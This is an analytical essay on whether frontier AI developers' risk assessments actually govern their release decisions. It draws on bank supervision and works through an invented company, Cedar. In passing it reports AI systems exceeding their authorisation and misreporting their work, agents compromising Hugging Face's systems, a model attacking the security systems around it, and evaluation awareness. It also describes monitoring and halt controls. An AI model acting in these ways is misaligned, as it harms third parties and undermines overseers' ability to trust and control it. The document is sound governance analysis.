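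Anthropic had to apply the higher level of protection if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. An inconclusive test therefore had the same consequence as a bad one, whereas under most thresholds it benefits the developer, because nothing happens until someone proves the danger. Obsolete reported that evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but released it with them anyway. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

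Anthropic thus reached different findings on two models on the same day, under the same policy, and gave them different safeguards. This is the nearest public equivalent to the German comparison of one borrower at two banks, and it is fairly good evidence that the assessment governed the safeguards. It is much weaker evidence that the assessment governed the release, because both models went on sale that day and nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have kept Opus 4 off the market.

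According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the ASL-3 standard in place when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it, because it expected that models in the near future might. Because of this preparation, an ASL-3 result no longer threatened the launch date by May, so the release did little to test the rule. The rule would have faced a harder test if the safeguards had still been three months from completion when the ASL-3 result came in.

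Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who already has access to the systems that handle the weights and sets out to steal them. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since stopping such an employee is very difficult and may belong at a higher level. Anthropic may also have met the old standard, but the public can't tell. As with xAI's missing thresholds, an examiner would ask whether anyone wrote down the reason for the change before they knew that Opus 4 would need the standard.

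### Two releases with late or missing reports

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, describing it as experimental, and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Neither case shows that the company ignored its assessment. Google's managers may have read complete test results in March and published them late, whereas Birch published on time and ignored the results. But when a report appears three weeks after the model, the public can't tell whether staff finished the tests before or after the launch.

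The reasons the two companies gave matter more than the delay. "Experimental" and "not a frontier model" are labels that a developer can apply to its own product, and each removed the duty to report when no one outside the company had seen a result. If a company uses such labels to decide which models need a published assessment, an examiner has to check the labels as well as the assessments.

Both companies have since published more regularly. Google published a report under its Frontier Safety Framework with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI announced its most worrying finding about GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks before releasing the model, and also published a system card. California has required some of this by law since January 2026. Its publication requirement depends on computing power, so OpenAI's opinion of whether a model counts as frontier matters less. A company could still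 dispute whether an experimental release is a deployment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before such abilities became common.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post by a critic of Anthropic, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he similarly claimed that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

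If his account is right, this is a strong example of a finding that changed a release. Outsiders know the finding and the action, but they don't know of a rule, written before the tests, that linked a given level of cyber ability to restricted access. Anthropic's managers may have followed such a rule, or they may have looked at the results and decided on the spot. They could have made a sensible decision about Mythos either way, but without a rule nobody could know what Anthropic would do with the next model, when its lead might be shorter and the pressure greater.

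Anthropic could also have had commercial reasons to restrict access. Large models are expensive to run, and a developer short of computing power may prefer a few big customers. Announcing that a model is too capable for general release is good publicity for the company's other products. These motives would explain a limited launch quite well but a four-month delay less well, because a company usually earns more by selling a better model than by advertising it. Nobody can tell how much each motive mattered without Anthropic's revenue forecasts and computing plans.

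The restriction applied only to customers. Anthropic's staff already had access to the model, despite the abilities that had ruled out a general release. Deploying it internally may have been the right decision, since staff were fewer and easier to monitor than the public, but almost nothing about that decision has been disclosed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI documented its handling of Astra more fully, because it published findings as they arrived. On the night of 6 August 2026, its staff concluded that they could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

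Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

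The assessment appears to have governed the development work. OpenAI stopped work on 7 August because of a finding from the night before, and a lower finding would have let it continue. The result was uncertain, but OpenAI acted on it, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. OpenAI also used the same definition of Critical in August and in September, so it did not move the threshold while it gathered evidence. The company stated that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody outside can audit that cost.

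Astra's release is harder to judge. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that sets no specific threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too low.

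At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including programs that screen conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A reasonable committee could accept or reject a 91.5% refusal rate, so it matters when the committee chose its standard. Stelling and colleagues wanted developers to set fixed conditions for both the danger and the safeguards. OpenAI had published a detailed condition for the danger but left the one for the safeguards to judgment.

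A Critical rating brought OpenAI more obligations, so it had little reason to exaggerate Astra's capabilities. Its finding that Astra was dangerous therefore needs less checking than its finding that the safeguards were enough. OpenAI also didn't rely on Astra's 100% score on a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities alone, because it worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 newer vulnerabilities and brought in experts, who watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

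The evidence on Astra's behaviour was favourable and therefore deserves more scrutiny. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they could not complete a task honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this evaluation awareness limits what the results can show.

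OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders don't know the original launch date. The rollout began 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI might have needed most of that time anyway to prepare to launch a product from its largest training run. Limiting early access also saves computing capacity. But OpenAI turned away customers who would have paid for the cyber tools, and it warned ordinary users that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. It would not have needed to do either if it were only managing a shortage of computing power.

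### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of unauthorised behaviour.

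OpenAI had planned to launch the model but held it back because of a test result. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 50 days later.

How much the case proves depends on the bar, and Jain gave no figure for it. If OpenAI had decided in August that a model must stay within its instructions in, say, 99 of 100 test tasks, and GPT-6.1 did so in only 96, the assessment governed the release. If managers instead read the results and disliked them, they exercised good judgment, but other managers might have shipped the same model. The best public evidence would be scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same test, along with the pass mark and the date OpenAI set it.

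OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. An agent that exceeds its authority or misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would complain about both faults. Because the existing Astra was also still on sale, the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it seems.

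The politics of that week make the motive even harder to isolate. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a few days earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and its president was due at the White House the following day. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing. To separate fear of embarrassment from the test result as reasons for the delay, an examiner would need to know when the researchers first objected and whether managers had agreed to the delay before the company's disclosures.

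### Pauses after incidents

An incident can force a decision that no scheduled assessment had required. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research. Even a company's own account does not always make clear whether an assessment or an incident led to a pause.

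| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Gradually, as staff cleared each workload |
| OpenAI, two weeks in July and August | The incident, and by one account early evidence about Astra as well | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After staff had strengthened and tested the research systems |
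| OpenAI, from 7 August | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | As each workload met the standard |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run | The incident and the evidence about Astra | One large reinforcement learning run | 28 August, under new requirements |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | A second incident, during training | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | After 11 days |
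| Anthropic, November 2026 | A new security and alignment standard, by its own account | Pre-training of the next model | January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for the two-week pause. On 18 August it wrote that both the incident and the evidence about Astra had led it to slow down. On 1 September it described the pause as following the incident. Both can be true, since managers seldom act for a single reason. But only the finding about Astra came from a test that OpenAI had designed to trigger a response. The company would probably have paused in July even without its framework.

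A pause after an incident shows that a company can stop, which matters because a rule that calls for a pause means little if managers have never dared to order one. But it doesn't show that risk assessments govern the company's decisions. It may suggest the opposite, because an adequate assessment might have led the company to act before the damage. Similarly, if a bank tightened its lending after a wave of defaults, its supervisor would still want to know whether the bank's ratings had indicated the risk beforehand.

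The July incident also showed where OpenAI had been too optimistic. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not extended it to all other uses of models with tools. Its risk assessment did influence where it placed safeguards, but the assessment was incomplete. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. It seems to have required stronger safeguards for models it sold than for the same kind of model used internally.

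Since then OpenAI has adopted something much closer to a fixed rule. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule does not depend on a new decision by senior managers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

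An examiner could check this rule with unusual precision by counting the alerts, the alerts shown in time to be false alarms, and the pauses. If 40 alerts remained unresolved after half an hour, 40 pauses would show that the rule governed the staff's work, while only six would show that they treated it as advice.

The condition for ending the September pause was vaguer. Beaumont quotes OpenAI as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A company can satisfy that condition whenever it feels confident. OpenAI did make at least one definite change before resuming, cutting off the models' internet access during training. The pause lasted 11 days, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed resuming sooner and was overruled.

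### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to pre-training, which moved the start from November to January. He says no incident prompted it. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei had already argued for slower gains in capability in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

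*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". But Anthropic's managers chose the standard when they already knew the company fell short of it, and they will also decide when the company has met it.

Anthropic seems to have backed its announcement with real work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of people into security, alignment and monitoring and was moving well over 100 in all. It had also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number of fixes is hard to interpret, because a "problem" could be anything from an outdated program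 to a flaw that lets attackers in. The reassigned staff are better evidence, since they can no longer spend their time making models more capable.

The critic at techtrenches.dev reasonably asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause took place, since no outsider saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The critic's post also contains part of an answer. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay, telling investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against theft. The critic accepts that the schedule probably changed, and the prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay.

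It is less clear that the delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because a large index was adding the company that evening, so index funds had to buy its shares. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay.

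A company competing for customers, recruits and political goodwill can gain from a reputation for caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as close allies. Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, probably gives the fairest summary of Anthropic's record: sometimes it does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

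METR thought Anthropic had roughly reached its early-warning threshold for AI-assisted research by October, and better protection against theft of the model weights was due by then. A delay to protect the weights is roughly what an assessment near the threshold should lead to, but a company would also need one if its protections were already late. METR's embedded staff might be able to tell which reason applied.

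January will be a better test than November was. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic gave METR a written standard before then, an outsider could check whether the company started training because it had met the standard or because six weeks had passed.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, "costly delays". He did not name a detection rate at which the releases would go ahead.

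After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research can start earlier, once the company has approved the model for internal use. The wait gives evaluators time to test the model before it is used to help build its successor. However, the wait is 14 days whatever the evaluations find, so an assessment governs what happens only if Anthropic has also decided which results would make it wait longer. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety or security research.

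OpenAI and Anthropic may be holding back more than they have announced. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to employees, both companies have unreleased models that are more capable than anything on sale but harder to control in tests, and some may never reach the public. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had decided on a general halt, and OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before the article appeared.

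A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, and Anthropic told Axios that withholding a model does not eliminate the risk. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Patel expects wide use to help developers improve alignment.

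Under his proposal, an assessment that blocked a model's release would also stop the company from using it to develop the next model, which is its most valuable internal use. This would close the gap left by the decision on Mythos Preview, but it would also give the company a strong reason to release a model whose safety was in doubt. Safeguards that are adequate for a few hundred employees may not be adequate for millions of outside users, so a developer could sensibly use some models internally without releasing them.

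For now, the public learns about unreleased models mainly when a company chooses to mention them. OpenAI has explained why it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, but a model that exceeds its authority could do at least as much damage on the company's own systems as it could after release. An examiner would ask whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model after 28 September, with which tools, and who approved that use.

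## A worked examination of an invented developer

Cedar is an invented company, and so are its models, test scores and emails. It sells AI models to businesses and made eight releases in two years. In November of the second year, an examiner arrives and uses the procedure already described to find out whether Cedar's risk assessments governed those releases.

Cedar's safety framework relies on 50 cyberattack tasks, and its rule stayed the same throughout:

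- At a score below 50%, Cedar may release the model with ordinary safeguards.
- From 50% to 74%, only vetted security firms get the model's cyber tools.
- At 75% or more, nobody outside Cedar gets the model until the safeguards improve.
- At 45% to 49%, the evaluators must test again, with ten attempts at each task instead of one, and the higher score counts.

| Release | Assessment finished | Launch date promised on | Score | Action required | Action taken | Override |
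|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 Feb, year 1 | 17 Feb | 12% | None | Full release | None |
| 2 | 6 May | 12 May | 18% | None | Full release | None |
| 3 | 2 Sept | 9 Sept | 32% | None | Full release | None |
| 4 | 18 Nov | 20 Oct, subject to results | 56% | Restrict cyber tools | Restricted | None |
| 5 | 27 Jan, year 2 | 3 Feb | 22% | None | Full release | None |
| 6 | 14 Apr | 2 Apr, subject to results | 46%, then 52% on retest | Retest, then restrict | Retested and restricted | None |
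| 7 | 24 June | 9 Mar, unconditionally | 54%, revised to 48% | Restrict at 54%; retest at 48% | Full release | Yes |
| 8 | 6 Oct | 13 Oct | 41% | None | Full release | None |

### Release 4: a score that changed the safeguards

On 5 November, Cedar's marketing team drafted a launch page that offered the cyber tools to every customer. The evaluators reported a score of 56% on 18 November, and three days later the release committee voted to limit the tools to vetted firms. The page Cedar published on 2 December included that limit. The draft is valuable because it shows what Cedar would have done if the score had been lower, which the public could never have seen.

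The examiner still has to check that the score caused the change. A company might also drop a feature because it lacks computing power, but Cedar had already reserved enough for a full launch. On 19 November, the head of sales complained by email that three large customers expected the tools. The committee's minutes record its reply that the rule left it no choice. Two of those customers then went to a competitor. In separate interviews, an evaluator and a product manager described the same rule.

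This is strong evidence that the assessment governed the safeguards, but no evidence about whether it governed the launch date, which didn't move, or about what Cedar would do at 75%.

Release 6 is almost as informative, although the score was lower. It first scored 46%, and the product team could have launched it without restrictions if the evaluators had stopped there. The retest took eight days and could only leave the launch plan unchanged or make it worse for sales. Cedar ran it anyway, got 52% and restricted the tools.

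### Release 7: a score that followed the launch plan

On 9 March, Cedar's chief executive told a trade conference that the next model would launch on 1 July with cyber tools for everyone. Unlike the promises for releases 4 and 6, this one had no condition.

The evaluators got their first score on 12 June. The model had solved 27 of the 50 tasks, or 54%. On 15 June, the head of product asked them to "take another look" at the test, and two days later they removed six tasks as unrealistic. The model had solved all six, so its score fell to 21 out of 44, or 48%. Cedar published that figure in the system card without mentioning the first one.

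Cedar has a partial defence. In February, an evaluator had reported that the solutions to two of the six tasks had leaked onto the internet. A model can solve such a task from memory, so removing it is reasonable. But removing only those two gives 25 out of 48, or 52%, a score at which the rule would still have required restrictions.

Nobody had complained about the other four tasks before the first score arrived. If the evaluators had picked four of the remaining 48 without regard to the results, there was about a 6.5% chance that the model had solved all four. That is suspicious but could be bad luck, and unrealistic tasks may also be easier than realistic ones. Two other facts are harder to explain. Removing the same tasks from the results of the previous model, release 6, would have lowered its score from 52% to 48%, because it had solved five of them. Yet Cedar never rescored release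 6 or lifted its restrictions, so customers could get cyber tools from the newer, stronger model but not from the older one. Cedar also skipped the retest that its own rule required at 48%.

The strongest evidence is again a draft. On 9 June, three days before the evaluators had any score, the communications team wrote that the model "remains below our threshold for restricted access". Staff often prepare announcements early, but a careful team might have written two versions, and the examiner finds only one.

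The record for Release 8 shows no override, but the evaluators used the shortened test. The model solved 18 of its 44 tasks, or 41%, which was too low to require a retest. It had also solved all six of the removed tasks when the evaluators tried them out of curiosity. With the four disputed tasks restored and the two leaked ones left out, the score is 22 out of 48, or 46%, so Cedar should have tested again, though nobody knows what the retest would have found.

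### What eight releases can prove

An examiner might hope to skip all this reading and count how often a company changed its plans. Suppose a developer whose assessments govern its decisions changes its plan in 25% of releases, and one whose assessments don't does so in 3%, for instance because a result is too embarrassing to ignore. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. If each release is independent and a developer changes its plan at rate r, the probability of exactly k changes in eight releases is:

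(number of ways to choose k releases from 8) × r^k × (1 − r)^(8 − k)

The probability of no changes is 0.75⁸, or 0.10, for the governed developer and 0.97⁸, or 0.78, for the ungoverned one. A record without changes is therefore about eight times as likely from an ungoverned developer. The probability of exactly two changes is 0.31 for the governed developer and 0.02 for the ungoverned one, so that record is about 15 times as likely from a governed developer.

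Cedar made two changes, which is 15 times as likely for a governed developer as for an ungoverned one. The odds that Cedar is governed also depend on what the examiner believed beforehand, so they aren't necessarily 15 to 1. An examiner who thought one developer in four was governed would start at odds of 3 to 1 against and end at about 5 to 1 in favour, a probability of 83%.

The ratio is also sensitive to how a single release is classified. If Cedar had restricted release 4 for commercial reasons, the examiner would have only one genuine change to count, and the ratio would drop from 15:1 to 1.4:1. One change in eight has a probability of 0.27 for a governed developer and 0.19 for an ungoverned one, so it hardly distinguishes them.

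The assumed rates matter just as much:

| Governed developer changes | Ungoverned developer changes | No changes in eight favours | Two changes in eight favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of plans | 3% of plans | Ungoverned, 47 to 1 | Governed, 10 to 1 |
| 25% | 3% | Ungoverned, 8 to 1 | Governed, 15 to 1 |
| 25% | 10% | Ungoverned, 4 to 1 | Governed, 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 3% | Ungoverned, 1.8 to 1 | Governed, 7 to 1 |
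| 5% | 3% | Ungoverned, 1.2 to 1 | Governed, 2.5 to 1 |

In the bottom row, a record with no changes provides almost no evidence, and that row may best describe a safe developer. If a company builds only modest models, or finishes strong safeguards well before it needs them, its rule will seldom require a new plan. At rates of 5% and 3%, it would take about 220 releases without a change to reach odds of 100 to 1, which is 55 years at Cedar's pace. If no model ever came near a threshold, a perfectly governed developer would change nothing, while an ungoverned one might still change a few plans for other reasons, so counting changes would make the ungoverned developer look better governed.

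It makes more sense to look only at the releases where the rule required restrictions. These were releases 4, 6 and 7, using release 7's original score, and Cedar complied on two of them. Suppose a governed developer complies 95% of the time and an ungoverned one 10%. The probability of complying exactly twice in three is then 0.135 for a governed developer and 0.027 for an ungoverned one, so the odds in Cedar's favour are 5 to 1, down from 15 to 1. The count of eight had treated release 7 as a release without a change.

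Even this figure is reliable only if Cedar behaves the same way before every release, and the documents suggest it doesn't. Cedar followed its rule when customers knew the plan might change but abandoned it when the chief executive had publicly promised a date, so an average of the two would predict neither kind of release well.

For a company with few such occasions, the examiner has to rely on how it prepared for results it didn't get. Release 3 scored 32%, well below the threshold, but the evaluators had forecast a 20% chance of 50% or more, so a product manager spent a week drafting a second launch plan that didn't include general access to the cyber tools. Cedar never needed the plan, but the work put into it suggests that the product team expected the company to follow the rule. Such a record is also harder to fake than a count of changes is to inflate. A company that knows an examiner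 rewards changes can plan a broader launch than it wants and then "restrict" it to what it intended all along.

### Grading the findings

Bank supervisors usually grade a failed requirement by how serious it is. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covered 65 banks and produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 90 per bank. If one finding had been enough to lose approval to use a model, hardly any bank would have kept it. The ECB grades each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), according to its actual or potential effect on the bank's finances, capital, governance or control of risk. About 30% of the findings were F3 or F4. The ECB concluded that banks could go on using their models, though some only with limits.

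Some evidence suggests that supervisors should grade findings instead of counting them. In *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund compared the open findings at 50 banks from 2014 to 2020 with the extra risk-weighted assets that supervisors had imposed. The number of F4 findings explained the size of these additions, but the numbers of less serious findings did not, even in combination with serious ones. The result is partly circular, since the ECB considers the effect on capital when it chooses the grade. It still suggests that many minor findings together did not have the same effect as a serious one.

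Reviewers of AI developers have no settled scale for rating compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe scales based on pass or fail, degrees of compliance such as "partially compliant", and degrees of confidence that the company complied, and note that few reviewers use the last. For a use test, it is worth combining the severity of a fault with the examiner's confidence in the finding, because an examiner may be more certain of a minor fault than of a serious one.

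| Finding at Cedar | Severity | Confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators changed the test for release 7 after seeing the score, at the head of product's request | Very high | High | Restrict the cyber tools within 7 days |
| Cedar skipped the retest of release 7 | High | High | Retest within 30 days |
| Release 8 may belong above the threshold | High | Low | Retest within 30 days, with the examiner present |
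| The system card left out the first score | Moderate | High | Publish a correction within 14 days |
| No rule says who may change a test, or when | Moderate | High | Adopt one before the next release |
| Minutes are missing for release 2, which scored 18% | Low | High | Recommendation, without a deadline |

The examiner concludes that Cedar's assessments governed releases 4 and 6 but not release 7. The question is still open for release 8. The other four releases did not test the rule, although the preparations for release 3 count slightly in Cedar's favour. The overall grade is "partly governed", with one very serious failure.

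Cedar should see these findings before they are final, because the examiner may be wrong. A list of all six faulty tasks, dated before 12 June, would overturn the most serious finding, though it would not excuse the missing retest.

### How banks repair a failure

If an EU bank no longer meets the conditions for using its own risk estimates, it must tell its supervisor. Under Article 146 of *Capital Requirements* (2013), part of the EU's banking regulation, it must then either present a plan for a timely return to compliance or prove that the failure has no material effect. The use test is one of these conditions, so a bank whose lending staff had stopped using its ratings would have the same two options.

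The UK kept this rule, and its supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has explained how it reads "immaterial". *Permission to use the IRB approach* (2024) treats a failure as immaterial only if it has minimal impact on both the quantitative and the qualitative aspects of the bank's approach. *Materiality of non-compliance* (2022) also requires a bank to consider all its failures together. Cedar would struggle to call its failures immaterial under this test. It could describe the four disputed tasks, the missing retest and the omitted score as three small lapses, but together they turned a restricted release into an unrestricted one and hid the difference from the public.

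The European Commission requires the supervisor to judge whether a bank's plan would cure the failure and whether its timetable is reasonable, given the seriousness of the failure, the work needed to repair it and the bank's resources. The supervisor then monitors progress and, at the end, checks compliance again using the same methods as in any other assessment. These details may change because the European Banking Authority has announced a further review of the regulation, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach*.

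The bank does not get the benefit of a faulty estimate while it carries out the repair. The ECB can add three things to its decisions:

- A recommendation has no legal force and no deadline.
- An obligation is a compulsory repair with a deadline, but the bank can use its model in the meantime.
- A limitation restricts or alters the use of the model until the bank has made the repair. The ECB might exclude some loans from the model, or make the bank multiply its probabilities of default by a set factor.

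Of the 253 decisions that followed the ECB's review, 74% contained at least one limitation. The limitations, together with model changes the ECB approved during the review, raised the risk-weighted assets under those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Bahrain's central bank likewise considers requiring extra capital for as long as a failure lasts (CBB, 2008).

Limitations cost banks far more than fines do. Beyer and Kund put the extra capital required in the period they studied at double-digit billions of euros, while the ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 came to €44.3 million. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because a bank still owns the extra capital it has to hold but loses the money it pays in fines. But a limitation also removes the advantage the bank gained from its low estimate, and it ends when the bank fixes the problem, which gives the bank a reason to fix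 it quickly.

If the bank seems unlikely to fix the problem within a suitable period, the supervisor can, as a last step, withdraw the bank's permission or limit it to the areas where the bank complies. Article 101 of the EU's banking directive, *Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*, set out both options in the version in force at the end of 2020.

### A proportionate response for Cedar

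Cedar can put most of its repairs into a plan with dates. The most important is to give control of the test to someone outside the product team, who must approve any change before the evaluators see a score. If a fault emerges later, Cedar must rescore earlier models in the same way and publish both results.

Bank deadlines would be too long for Cedar. The ECB gave banks 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of the obligations it imposed, and less than 12 months for only a quarter. Cedar would make four to six releases in 12 to 18 months. An examiner should therefore set a developer's deadlines partly in releases, with the most urgent repairs due before the next one.

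In the meantime, Cedar could add six points to every new score, the amount by which it had lowered the score of release 7. This is roughly equivalent to the factor that the ECB applies to probabilities of default. A model that scored 45% would count as 51%, and only vetted firms would get its cyber tools. The Commission warns that a margin of caution must not replace correcting the model. The same applies here, because after a year the product team would plan around the extra six points.

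The doubt about release 8 calls for a retest rather than a penalty. If the retest gives 50% or more, Cedar restricts the cyber tools. Otherwise, the release stands. Whether Cedar should restrict the tools during the 30 days of testing is a matter of judgment. One precedent is the ECB's faster procedure for changed bank models, which lets a bank use the new model before an on-site review. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models*, a floor limits any capital saving until that review is complete. By that logic, Cedar would keep selling the model but suspend general access to the cyber tools until it had the retest result.

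Delay is the most burdensome response, so it should apply only to releases that the failure could affect. Release 9, due in January, is a stronger successor to release 8, and its launch date is already public. Cedar broke its rule before in the same circumstances, so release 9 should wait until the new rule on test changes is in force and the examiner has seen the evaluators use it. A small translation model due in December can go ahead. Holding it back would punish Cedar without making anyone safer, and it would discourage the staff from cooperating with examiners.

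Homewood and colleagues describe a voluntary version of this response. Before a review starts, the company names the areas in which compliance matters most and the actions it will delay if it fails to comply in any of them. Setting the penalty in advance prevents an argument about it once everyone knows the result. But the company can count only the findings it agrees with, and Cedar's chief executive would be unlikely to agree with the finding about release 7. Homewood and colleagues also warn that a company in a hurry to launch may choose an inadequate repair. The examiner or the supervisor should therefore decide when the delay ends.

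At that point the examiner should examine how Cedar handled release 9, because a new policy document would not show that Cedar follows it. If release 9 scored 30%, the repair remains largely untested and the examiner should return for release 10.

If Cedar fails again, the comparison with banks becomes less helpful. A bank that loses permission to use its own estimates can keep lending, because the standardised approach sets how much capital it must hold. AI developers have no equivalent. A supervisor could let an outside evaluator decide whether Cedar's models had reached the threshold, or could restrict the cyber tools in every release whatever the score. Either could work for a single, well-defined danger such as cyberattacks. For risks that nobody yet knows how to test, the only fallback may be to withhold the model.

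## Whether binding assessments would become less honest

Cedar's evaluators dropped six tasks from a test after a score of 54% threatened a launch that the chief executive had already promised. Birch, whose test results only "inform" its releases, published an accurate score, and its testers would have had no reason to lower a bad one. Because Cedar's assessment was binding, its staff had a reason to falsify it. If that happened often, a use test would deprive the public of honest information about AI risks and might stop few dangerous releases.

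### Why release differs from lending

The Basel Committee expected a bank to keep its probabilities of default (PDs) accurate if its own loan officers relied on them. Understating a PD reduces the bank's capital requirement by the same amount however widely the bank uses it, but wider use means the bank loses more money on mispriced loans.

The release decision is both the main use of an AI developer's risk assessment and what a supervisor wants to control. A favourable result earns the company a little good publicity if the assessment has no effect on the release, but it can be worth a product launch if the assessment decides it. Much of the harm from a mistaken release also falls on people outside the company.

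The earlier model of a bank's incentives needs some changes to allow for this. Let p be the developer's honest view of a model's risk, on a scale from 0 to 100, and r the figure it publishes. Let b be how firmly the assessment binds the decision, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (it decides). The developer chooses r to make this cost as small as possible:

(a + b·v)·r + (h + b·m)·(p − r)²

- a is what the company gains from each point it takes off the figure even if no decision depends on it.
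- v is what it gains in addition when the decision depends on the figure.
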